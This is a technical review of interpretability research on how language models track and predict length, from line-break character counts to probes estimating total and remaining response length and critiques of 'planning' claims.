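Size alone doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 has over a billion parameters and reached 20%, while Pythia-410m reached 64%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. Probe scores don't explain the differences either, since the two Pythia models have almost the same R² but one is nearly twice as accurate as the other, and Gemma-3-4B does well despite a low R². A count that a probe can read is evidently not enough for accuracy, because the model also has to compare the count with the line width. As with the summarisation probes, a low score doesn't show that the count is missing.

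The best probe for each of these models came after the first two layers, whereas Haiku's count was already very accurate in those layers. T-Tech notes that these probe results are only correlational, so a model may not use the count in the layer where probes read it best.

The shape of the curve differs too. In most of the open models, three directions captured well over 90% of the variation, whereas in Haiku it took six to capture 95%. In three of the open models, the curve completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the text. The analysis itself may have produced this match, because this kind of analysis often turns any gradual change into a wave about as long as the measured range.

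*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the relevant directions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. The curve did not make a second turn. So "helix" describes the curve's shape over ordinary line lengths and doesn't mean that the model has a counter that keeps cycling.

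They also confirmed that the count has a causal role. They took three directions at layer 5 from the average hidden states at each count. At a width of 150, removing these directions raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the three directions that their trained probes used barely changed the error for widths up to 150. A probe can therefore read the count well from directions that the model does not need.

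Todd and colleagues then tried to improve line breaking by training a small set of added weights in the first six layers. The average error covers widths up to 300.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error, characters |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 |
| Trained to predict the text, including newlines | 4.6 |
| Trained only to make the count curve a cleaner helix | 7.3 |
| Trained only to make the count easier to read as one number | 7.9 |
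| Original, with the cleaner helix copied in | 12.9 |

Training the internal count, with no reward for correct newlines, removed almost half of the error. This supports the count's role, but the fourth row shows that most of the benefit did not depend on the helix. Copying the three trained directions into the original model hardly helped, so they don't explain the benefit either. Copying the whole layer-5 hidden state reproduced the improvement, so the training must have changed other information in that layer too.

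### The same comparison with other limits

This mechanism has uses beyond line breaks. Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The lengths were almost always exact for requests of up to ten words. Errors grew slowly beyond that, and the median error at 24 words was still under four words.

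The target is stored at the token "-word" in the prompt. When the team replaced this token's hidden state with one from a request for a shorter sentence, the final word became much more likely at the shorter length. The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and then lost most of its effect. Three heads in layer 18 read the target from this token, and their combined output was strongest just before the end of the sentence. The same three heads compare position and length in texts with repeated random strings.

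In those texts, the closing delimiter of each string stores the length, much as a newline stores the width in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues copied the activations at these delimiters from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters into prompts with strings of 30 to 50. The model then usually predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. Probes built from the layer's attention output also responded near the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables, where the model has to infer the limit. The team chose the three heads by the size of their outputs and did not switch them off, so the evidence that the model relies on them is weaker than the evidence for Haiku's line count.

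The geometry doesn't extend to everything that can be counted. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found simple curves when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself, but representations with more dimensions or no coherent shape when it had to combine information from several positions. A model also has to add up the characters on a line across positions, so line breaking may be an unusually well-organised case. The rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models.

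### How the curve forms in training

To find out whether the count curve forms before or after a model learns to break lines, researchers have to observe the model during training. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracked both in a small transformer that learned this task on synthetic text. The curve emerged during a fairly abrupt transition, at the same time as accurate newline predictions.

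Early in training, removing the directions that encode the count had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same removal damaged newline prediction more and more, so the model came to depend on the curve as it formed. Starting with smaller weights delayed this transition.

All the lines in this experiment had the same width, so the model could store the limit in its weights. Haiku has to infer the width from each new text. The experiment therefore shows how a count can form, but not how a model learns to compare it with a changing limit.

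### Why a 500-word target is harder

At 4.5 characters per token, a 150-character line has only about 33 tokens, while a 500-word answer has about 650. The character count restarts at every newline, so an error on one line doesn't carry over to the next. Even within this task, Todd and colleagues found larger errors on wider lines, and the helix fitted poorly beyond 150 characters.

Earlier lines also serve as examples of the limit. With only one to three of them, Llama-3.1-8B missed the limit by an average of 33 characters, compared with 13.5 overall. A request for 500 words usually comes without a 500-word example to match.

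Training gives a model many more examples of line endings than of text endings. Fixed-width text is common, and Michaud and colleagues, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found newline prediction among the 400 most prominent skills of a model with just 70 million parameters. A 500-word text has about 3,000 characters, or 40 lines of 75 characters, so a model trained on it gets feedback on 40 line endings but only one text ending. Signals for the length of a whole response therefore have to develop from much sparser feedback.

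Breaking a line is also simpler than ending an answer at the right length. A line break depends only on whether the next word fits, and it can go between almost any two words without changing what the text says. To end a 500-word answer well, the model has to start wrapping up long before the limit, when the number of words it still needs is uncertain.

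## Expected length before the first word

A model could use an estimate of its answer's length to set the level of detail early. Researchers have looked for such an estimate in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first token of its response. Through attention, this state has collected information from the whole prompt, but none of the response exists yet.

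Researchers train a probe to predict the total length T from this state. The probe can succeed even if the state doesn't contain T as a number. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the response, so anyone with a copy of the model could work out T from the prompt alone. Even a state that recorded only "a maths problem with three steps" would allow a decent guess. The evidence that the state represents length therefore depends on how accurate a simple probe is, and on whether it beats a predictor that sees only the prompt's text.

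The same hidden state can also be used to predict aspects of the output other than its length. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which answer the model would choose after writing out an explanation. They used the probe's prediction when its confidence was high and the model's own answer otherwise. Over 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. On one dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. The probes tended to be less reliable when the model's output was longer.

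### Six attributes of a future response

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included length in a broader study of what a model's hidden states predict about its response.

| What the probe predicts | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Answer a general question |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step |
| Which animal appears | Continue a story with a new animal character |
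| Which option the model picks | Explain briefly, then choose |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | Analyse a hard question, then choose |
| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | Discuss the statement, then agree or express doubt |

The team tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models always picked the most probable token. The probes were small nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, and the team searched for the model layer and probe size that worked best.

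For both length and reasoning steps, the predictions for the fine-tuned models clustered around the true values. The base models showed weaker but still positive correlations. Probes trained on one dataset, such as grade-school maths, still showed strong correlations on another, such as competition maths, although their predictions were less accurate. A correlation shows whether the probe ranks responses correctly, but not how large its errors are in tokens, because it would stay the same if every prediction were 100 tokens too high.

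About 16 hidden units were enough to predict both attributes, and the middle layers gave the best predictions. Dong and colleagues also compared ten fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each model family, the probes predicted length better for larger models, but size did not explain differences between families. Larger models may contain a better estimate of length, or their answers may be easier to predict because they are more regular in length.

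To get more data, the team cut responses off at random points and added the hidden states at those points, with new labels. The scores don't separate these mid-response states from the states at the end of the prompt, which makes the results harder to interpret. The team did keep all the examples from one response in the same data split, so a probe could not interpolate between neighbouring positions.

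Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models performed at about chance or worse, and the fine-tuned models did only slightly better, still far worse than the probes. They conclude that models encode more about their future output than they can report. But the comparison is uneven, because the probes were trained on many examples of true lengths and the models got no such feedback.

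### A linear probe on seven datasets

Merzouk and colleagues ran a stricter test with their Completion Length Probe, a linear probe that reads only the last token of the prompt and predicts T in tokens. They trained it on three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. In two of the seven datasets, the model must count up to or down from a number between 0 and 300. The other five are GSM8K, competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions with reasoning (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia (TriviaQA). The models generated their responses by sampling tokens with some randomness.

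Each cell below gives the probe's mean absolute error in tokens, followed by the error of always guessing the median length.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 29.7 / 150.2 | 31.2 / 147.7 | 135.1 / 263.2 |
| Counting down | 5.3 / 150.2 | 8.4 / 150.6 | 35.9 / 265.1 |
| GSM8K | 42.3 / 58.7 | 80.5 / 116.2 | 74.9 / 84.8 |
| MATH | 115.3 / 166.3 | 132.1 / 194.1 | 132.3 / 174.7 |
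| MMLU-Pro | 117.2 / 204.2 | 134.9 / 204.8 | 131.5 / 196.2 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 141.7 / 212.2 | 199.1 / 272.6 | 165.4 / 195.8 |
| TriviaQA | 44.2 / 57.9 | 110.8 / 160.6 | not run |

The probe did better than the constant guess in all 20 cases. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of the constant guess's. The comparison slightly favours the constant guess, because the team set it to the median length of the test responses, and the median gives the lowest average absolute error. They trained the probe on squared error instead, which pulls its predictions towards the mean.

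The very low errors for counting down are the least informative about ordinary responses. Both the training set and the test set contain every n from 0 to 300, so the probe had already seen each test prompt. The gap between the two counting tasks is more informative. Both prompts fix the length equally well, yet the error was about four to six times as large for counting up, depending on the model. A likely reason is that a model counting down has to write n first, so the last hidden state must contain it, whereas a model counting up starts with 0 whatever n is. If so, the probe succeeds at counting down largely because n, which determines the length, is also the next thing the model will write.

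In a single run with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the probe's error was 49.5 tokens, compared with 69.9 for the constant guess, a ratio of 0.71. The ratio for Llama-3.1-8B was almost the same, at 0.72. Dong and colleagues found an effect of size only within model families, so this similarity across families doesn't contradict their result.

### What the prompt's text gives away

Long or complicated questions tend to get long answers. To see how much of the probe's success comes from such regularities, Merzouk and colleagues predicted T from the prompt's surface features alone, using ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. The features were the prompt's length and its word counts, with more weight on rare words.

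| Predictor of total length (Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K) | Mean absolute error, tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 |
| Completion Length Probe | 42.3 |

The surface features reduced the error by 8.2 tokens and the probe by 16.4, so half of the probe's gain can be achieved without looking inside the model. The other half might still come from the prompt's meaning, since word counts ignore word order and the structure of the problem.

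*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) narrows this down by including a stronger text-only predictor in a comparison of ways to predict length before generation. Such predictions help operators schedule requests and reserve memory. The text-only predictor was DistilBERT, a small language model that read the prompt but had no access to the hidden states of the model that would write the response. Another predictor was a nonlinear probe on the last prompt token. The target was the median length of 16 responses to the same prompt, so the errors aren't directly comparable with those of Merzouk and colleagues. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were as follows, in tokens.

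| Prompts | Constant median | DistilBERT | Best probe | Average spread of the 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 59.6 | 41.6 | 30.4 | 32.9 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 57.3 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| Long documents | 146.1 | 72.2 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| Chat | 264.9 | 185.8 | 113.6 | 56.1 |

Outside coding, DistilBERT achieved between 52% and 79% of the probe's improvement, both here and for Llama-3-8B. In coding it did worse than the constant guess, perhaps because it had only 374 training prompts. DistilBERT predicts length from the prompt alone, without access to the larger model's internal state. The probe's remaining advantage could come from an internal estimate of length or from the larger model's better representation of the prompt's meaning.

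### The limit set by random sampling

Suppose a model answers the same question three times, and random sampling produces answers of 150, 180 and 260 tokens. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical each time, so a probe has to make the same prediction for all three. The best single prediction is 180 tokens, which is off by an average of about 37.

The median is the best guess for any distribution of lengths. As Wang and colleagues show, raising the guess from a to a + 1 changes the expected miss by

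2 × P(T ≤ a) − 1

because the miss grows by one token for responses of at most a tokens and shrinks by one for longer responses. The change is negative until half of the responses are at or below the guess. The average distance from the median is then the lowest possible error.

Merzouk and colleagues estimated this limit by generating ten new responses to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test prompts with Llama-3.1-8B. Response lengths differed from the median of all ten by an average of 30.0 tokens. This estimate is a little too low because each response helps determine the median it is compared with. Comparing each response with the median of the other nine gave 34.8 tokens, which is a little too high because nine responses give only a rough estimate of the median. The true limit is between these two figures.

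The probe's error of 42.3 tokens is therefore only about 7 to 12 tokens above the lowest error any prompt-only predictor could achieve. Merzouk and colleagues calculate that the probe achieves 69% of the possible improvement over the constant guess, using the upper estimate of that lowest error. With the lower estimate, the share is 57%.

Length also varies substantially in other settings. In the eight combinations of model and prompt type that Wang and colleagues tested, the typical spread was between 11.5% and 18.2% of the median length. Some responses were far longer than the rest. In six examples that the team selected, the longest response was about two to four times the median. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports the same kind of long tail for 1,000 chat prompts with 100 responses each.

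For maths and long documents, the best probe's error in the table above is smaller than the spread. This is possible because Wang and colleagues scored predictions against the median of 16 responses, which removes most of the randomness. For chat, the error is twice the spread. They attribute this to the uncertainty of open-ended prompts, but the median should remove most of that uncertainty too, so the probe is probably missing real differences between prompts.

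### Does the model plan its length?

Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning". They define planning as having hidden states that encode a later attribute of the response that the next token doesn't reveal, so an accurate probe is enough to show planning. *LARFT* (2026), a study of length instructions, similarly treats a probe at the first generated token as a test of planning. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the term because their results don't show that the model uses the length estimate.

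The disagreement is partly about definitions, but "planning" could stand for any of three claims about the model:

- Forecast: the hidden state contains an estimate of the likely length, whether or not anything later depends on it.
- Commitment: the hidden state sets a length, and later steps use it to decide how much to write and when to stop.
- By-product: the hidden state identifies the task and its difficulty, which help to predict the next token. Length can be decoded only because it is correlated with them.

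In the resampling experiment, the same hidden state led to responses that differed by dozens of tokens, so the final length must depend partly on the random sampling of tokens. This rules out a commitment to an exact length, but not to a rough one, such as a short paragraph.

Perhaps the best evidence for such a commitment comes from models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state just before the reasoning began. On MATH problems, the predicted and actual numbers correlated at 0.84 for one model and above 0.8 for a range of others. They then subtracted the average state for the easiest problems from the averages for harder ones. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it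 made the reasoning shorter.

This shows that the vector affects length, but the team built it from differences in difficulty. Adding it may make the model treat an easy problem as hard, which would lengthen its reasoning even if the model had no representation of length. Subtracting it also generally lowered accuracy, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would compare problems of equal difficulty that lead to reasoning of different lengths.

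Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer a way to test where such a signal comes from. In ordinary training, errors on later tokens also adjust how the model computes earlier hidden states, so it can learn to store information purely for later use. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Alternatively, the information most useful for the current token may happen to help later ones too, which they call breadcrumbs. They trained models without the feedback from later tokens. On an artificial task that required preparation, these models did little better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, the loss in performance was small for models the size of GPT-2 but no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

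They did not examine response length, but their method would apply to it. If a length probe worked just as well on a model trained without feedback from later tokens, the signal would have arisen as a by-product. Later steps might still use it, so testing whether the model relies on the signal requires a different experiment.

Studies of rhyme show what that experiment could look like. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) count something as a plan only if an early hidden state influences the later goal and the words in between lead up to that goal. In 23 models, they changed the hidden state at the end of a poem's first line to steer the model toward a different rhyme, and the second line then usually ended with that rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed. For example, one model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a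 golden light".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that a model can rhyme correctly without planning the rhyme. Earlier work had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku on one couplet. Given the same couplet, Gemma-2-2B produced the rhyme "habit", but its internal features for this word affected the output only at the final step, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

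*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the clearest warning for length probes. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the newline after the first line, and these worked well for the largest models in three families. When they replaced the newline's hidden states with those from a poem with a different rhyme, the new rhyme appeared in 67% of completions by Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 7% for the other 13 models. Replacing the states at the last word of the first line worked much better in most of those 13, including Llama-3.1-70B at 75%. These models evidently get the rhyme from that word when they need it, even though a probe can already read it at the newline. Changing the states at that word may therefore alter the cue rather than a plan, which also weakens some of the evidence from Maar and colleagues.

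A similar experiment for length would use two prompts with the same task and difficulty, one of which usually gets longer answers. Researchers would copy only the length signal from one prompt's last hidden state to the other's, because copying the whole state would also transfer information about the task. If the signal were a forecast that nothing uses, the length would stay the same. If it were a commitment, the length would change, and the model would include more or less detail from the start instead of just stopping later or earlier. If it were a by-product of task and difficulty, there should be little left to copy between matched prompts.

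A negative result at the last prompt token would not rule out a length estimate, because every later token can also attend to the rest of the prompt. A model could recompute the appropriate length from the question at each step, much as most of the models that Ma and Rui tested went back to the rhyme word.

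## Remaining length during generation

Once a response is under way, the baseline for a probe to beat is the countdown from the total length predicted at the end of the prompt:

estimated remaining length = max(predicted total − t, 0)

The countdown can't adjust to anything that happens during the response, so it continues unchanged even if random sampling leads the model into a longer solution.

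Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a second linear probe, which they trained on every token of the responses. This second probe uses the hidden states of all layers at the current token and does not receive t as an input.

### A four-token answer

They illustrate the comparison with a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?"

| Predictor | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average miss |
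|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remaining length | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Probe | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown falls at the right rate but starts five tokens too high, so it is wrong by five at every step. A countdown that started too low would reach zero early and stay there until the response ended. The probe makes a new estimate at each token, so it can correct earlier errors. Unlike the countdown, though, its estimate can also rise, as it does from 3 to 4 between the second and third tokens, even though the true remaining length always falls by one.

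### Results in 20 cases

Each cell below gives the mean absolute error in tokens for the constant, the countdown and the probe, in that order.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 / 29.8 / 34.4 | 116.5 / 31.6 / 33.4 | 197.5 / 137.8 / 69.5 |
| Counting down | 117.8 / 4.8 / 4.4 | 117.8 / 8.6 / 4.5 | 200.2 / 37.4 / 20.8 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 / 44.0 / 36.6 | 124.3 / 94.5 / 76.7 | 91.7 / 82.9 / 66.9 |
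| MATH | 151.2 / 123.3 / 109.9 | 178.8 / 131.9 / 123.1 | 161.4 / 132.2 / 122.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 / 123.3 / 123.6 | 184.8 / 127.2 / 133.5 | 171.1 / 141.1 / 138.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 / 129.1 / 131.5 | 219.0 / 191.8 / 196.0 | 179.7 / 158.2 / 133.6 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 / 60.9 / 50.1 | 151.0 / 140.9 / 116.8 | not run |

The probe beat the constant in all 20 cases. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, lost to it by more than a token in five, and came within a token of it in two. On GSM8K, MATH and TriviaQA, it beat the countdown with every model tested. Four of the five losses were on counting up and the long reasoning problems, and the fifth was with Olmo on MMLU-Pro.

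If the probe does worse than the countdown, that doesn't show that the estimate stays fixed after the prompt, because the countdown is given the exact number of tokens written, t, while the probe has to recover it from a weighted sum of the hidden states. A predictor given both the hidden states and t would be a fairer test of whether the states add anything, but Merzouk and colleagues don't report one.

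In the two counting tasks, the accuracy of the Llama probe depended heavily on the form of the information. Its error was only 4.4 tokens when the model counted down, because the number just written almost determines how much is left. The error was 34.4 tokens when the model counted up, since predicting the remaining length then requires the difference between the final number and the current one.

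Some of the smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Retraining the probe with a different random seed changed its error by less than a token, but separate runs differed more. The Llama probe's error on GSM8K was 36.6 tokens here, 34.5 in the run with shuffled labels and 38.8 in the transfer test, all below the countdown's 44.0. For Olmo on the long reasoning problems, however, the probe's error was higher than the countdown's here (196.0) but lower in the transfer run (178.0).

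### What an average gain can hide

On GSM8K, Llama's probe improved on the countdown by 7.4 tokens. This could come from better tracking throughout the response, or only from recognising that the end is near. Llama's responses on this dataset average about 230 tokens. Suppose a predictor kept the countdown's 44-token error for most of such a response and then became exact for the last 39 tokens. It would gain

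39 × 44 / 230 ≈ 7.5 tokens

on average. Maths answers often close with a recognisable sentence that states the result, so this is a plausible source of at least some of the gain. Errors broken down by position would settle the matter.

Merzouk and colleagues break the errors down by total response length. Llama's GSM8K probe was most accurate for responses of 130 to 220 tokens, with errors of about 20 to 30 tokens. Most of the training responses fell in that range. Errors rose to 40 to 50 tokens for responses of 80 to 110 tokens, and to 80 to 130 tokens for responses of 400 to 460.

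Even a predictor without access to the model's internal states should improve somewhat during the response. Random sampling makes the length uncertain at the end of the prompt, but each token written removes some of that uncertainty. A reader who has seen three of four solution steps can also estimate how much is left. For total length, the team compared the probe with predictors that used only the prompt's text. For remaining length, the equivalent baseline would be a separate model that reads the prompt and the response so far, but their study doesn't include one.

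The current token alone does not explain the probe's predictions of remaining length. In Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a probe on the initial token vectors did far worse than one on all layers together. Error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. By contrast, probes for the elapsed count in short summaries scored nearly perfectly as early as the second layer. This difference fits the idea that remaining length depends on the content of the response, which takes more processing than a count, but the models, tasks and probes also differed.

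### Using a probe on other kinds of text

If the probe found a general signal for remaining length, it should also work on tasks absent from its training data. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset at a time, applied it to the others, and divided its error by the error of always guessing the target dataset's median. A ratio below 1 means the probe did better than the constant guess. The ratios for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

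| Trained on | Counting up | Counting down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Counting down | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| GSM8K | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Across the three models, probes trained on natural language beat the constant guess on a new dataset in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28 cases. Both successes were on the other counting task, and none of the 22 tests on natural language succeeded.

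Merzouk and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the probes' training data. In a counting task, one number in the prompt fixes the length, so a probe can succeed by using any direction in the hidden states that correlates with that number. Natural-language responses vary in length for many reasons, so a probe trained on them has to find a more general direction.

Probes transferred best between MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts-1k, the two datasets with long, varied answers. On OpenThoughts-1k, the MMLU-Pro probe achieved 79% of the improvement that the dataset's own probe did. The OpenThoughts-1k probe achieved 77% on MMLU-Pro by the same measure. On GSM8K, the MMLU-Pro probe achieved only 21%, and the OpenThoughts-1k probe did much worse than guessing the median.

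A failure of this kind may be partly due to differences in answer length between datasets. A probe trained on long answers could rank GSM8K positions correctly by remaining length but overestimate that length at every position, and the overestimate would count fully towards its mean absolute error. Measuring correlations, or readjusting the probe's constant for each dataset, would distinguish this overestimation from incorrect ranking.

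Successful transfer to a new dataset is also ambiguous. When a dataset's answers have similar lengths, more text written means less text left, so a direction that encoded only how much text had been written could still beat a constant guess. The transfer results make it unlikely that the natural-language probes merely memorised one set of lengths, but they don't show that the shared signal is remaining length rather than progress through the response.

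### The jump at "Wait"

A better way to distinguish the two is to look for moments when the expected remaining length should rise while the elapsed count continues as usual. Models sometimes state an answer, write "Wait", and start again. In one example from Merzouk and colleagues, the probe predicted 7 more tokens just after the model gave an age as its answer. The estimate rose to 71 at the paragraph break two tokens later, and to 277 at the next token, "Wait". The model wrote about 800 more tokens, so the estimate moved in the right direction but remained far too low.

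The team chose that example from the responses with the largest errors, so they also ran a systematic test with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The probe's estimate rose more on average with "Wait" than with any other of the 7,938 distinct tokens. They then compared the 55 occurrences of "Wait" with 5,500 control tokens from other responses, matched for position and for the probe's accuracy on the response.

| | "Wait" | Matched controls |
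|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 55 | 5,500 |
| Average change in the estimate | +72.8 tokens | −0.7 tokens |
| Share of changes that were upward | 95% | 48% |

Neither the countdown nor a probe that read only the elapsed count could produce this jump. But 53 of the 55 occurrences were in the quarter of responses where the probe was least accurate, so the test doesn't show that the estimate was accurate before or after the jump.

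A jump need not mean that the model revised a plan, either. Suppose that after stating an answer, a model has a 90% chance of stopping within 5 tokens and a 10% chance of writing "Wait" and continuing for 300. The expected remaining length is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 34.5 tokens

Once the software picks "Wait", the remaining length is 300. A good forecast should jump at that point because the random choice has ruled out the early ending.

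Merzouk and colleagues point out a simpler possible explanation, since the matching didn't control for the token itself. In the training responses, "Wait" usually comes before a lot of further text, so the probe may have learned to add a fixed amount whenever it appears. Comparing occurrences of "Wait" that precede short and long continuations could test this. If the jumps were larger before the long ones, the hidden state would contain more than the word's typical effect.

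The systematic test covers one model, one dataset and one word, because the stronger models rarely retract an answer on GSM8K. Like the rest of the study, it excludes responses that reached the 1,024-token limit, so the results don't show whether a model's hidden states signal that a response will overrun it.

### Predictors built for scheduling

Much of the other work on remaining length aims to help servers schedule requests. A server that handles many requests together wastes less time if it runs those with short responses first and groups responses of similar length. *OUTLETS* (2026) distinguishes static prediction, which happens once after the model has processed the prompt, from dynamic prediction, which continues during the response. The model's hidden states are a convenient input for prediction because, as *LEAP* (2026) notes, the model has to process the prompt anyway.

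Whether the estimate comes from the model or from the predictor matters a great deal for interpreting the model, but not for this purpose.

Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, applied a small nonlinear predictor to the hidden states of a single token. They generated responses to 1,000 instructions with three models and took the states from layers 8 to 15. The predictor treats the eight layers as nodes in a fully connected graph. It passes information between the nodes twice, averages the nodes and converts the result into a number of tokens. The mean absolute errors, in tokens, were as follows.

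| Predictor | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 15.3 | 18.4 | 27.8 |
| Average of the eight layers | 15.7 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| All eight layers side by side | 14.1 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| Graph | 9.5 | 13.6 | 25.4 |

The authors attribute the graph's advantage to the way it combines information across layers. That explanation is doubtful. In the standard form of graph convolution, each node of a fully connected graph receives the same average, so after one step

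new state of every node = ReLU(W × average of the eight layers)

where W is a learned matrix and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The graph then does the same job as an ordinary small network on the averaged states. Its better scores probably come from another difference: the team trained it directly to minimise the absolute error, but trained the other predictors to choose among ranges of lengths.

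These errors look small beside those of Merzouk and colleagues, but most of Llama's responses had at most 150 tokens, and the comparison doesn't include a constant guess or a countdown. The paper's relative errors are also hard to believe. For Gemma, an average miss of 9.5 tokens could equal the reported 0.48% of the remaining length only if some responses had around 2,000 tokens left. The absolute errors do suggest that a single token's hidden states contain information about remaining length, but it may be no more than could be estimated from the number of tokens already generated and a typical total length.

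### Weighting the prompt by uncertainty

Reading only the last token of the prompt may miss information stored earlier. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, combined the hidden states of all prompt tokens and gave more weight to those where the model was less certain about the next token. They measured uncertainty by the entropy H, which is zero when one next token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

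H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)
weight of token i = exp(H(i)) / Σ exp(H(j))

The first sum covers the vocabulary and the second covers the prompt. A token with an entropy of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a token with an entropy of 1.

The predictor then assigns a probability to each of 20 length ranges and averages their midpoints, weighted by these probabilities, to get an estimate in tokens. Training gives the most credit to the correct range and less to its neighbours, so a near miss is penalized less than a distant one.

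The table gives the errors for Qwen2.5-7B with different ways of combining the prompt's hidden states. The last column covers maths, science and coding problems from reinforcement-learning runs, in which the model samples several responses to each prompt.

| Combination | Instructions with reasoning | Long documents | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 142.4 | 173.9 | 149.9 |
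| Last token only | 139.1 | 135.4 | 105.4 |
| Largest value of each unit | 137.9 | 122.7 | 98.5 |
| Weighted by entropy | 133.6 | 81.6 | 95.2 |

Entropy weighting reduced the error most on long documents, by 40% compared with using the last token, and by 4% and 10% on the other two tasks. When the prompt is long, probes that read only the last token may therefore underestimate how much information about length the model's states contain.

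The evidence for why entropy helps is weaker. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between a token's entropy and its importance for predicting length, but they measured it in BERT, a different and much smaller kind of language model. They also report results for GPT-4 and Claude-2 without explaining which model's hidden states they used. Neither GPT-4's nor Claude-2's hidden states are public, so these results are not evidence about what either model represents.

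The dynamic predictor also receives the hidden states of all the tokens generated so far and predicts the remaining length again at every step. This lowered the error on the reinforcement-learning task from 95.2 to 80.9 tokens, with most of the gain in the first few steps. The improvement confirms that the response contains useful new information. But it doesn't show that any single state contains the token count, because a predictor that receives one state per token could count the states itself.

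### Remaining length as a value function

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, gave the predictor even more to do. They took the idea of a value function from reinforcement learning, where it estimates the total future reward from a given point. Here each new token incurs a small penalty of 1 − γ, and each step into the future reduces the weight of a penalty by the factor γ, which is slightly below 1. With r tokens left, the penalties add up to

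value = −(1 − γ^r)

For some of their models the team set γ to 0.997, which gives the following values.

| Tokens left | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.003 |
| 100 | −0.26 |
| 500 | −0.78 |
| 1,000 | −0.95 |

The value always stays between −1 and 0, so a few extremely long responses can't dominate the training. It also links neighbouring tokens:

value now = −(1 − γ) + γ × value after the next token

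The formula can be reversed to recover a number of tokens,

r = log(1 + value) / log γ

but the result is too low when the remaining length is uncertain. Suppose a response is equally likely to continue for 100 or 1,000 tokens. The average value is about −0.60, which converts to 309 tokens, although the expected remaining length is 550.

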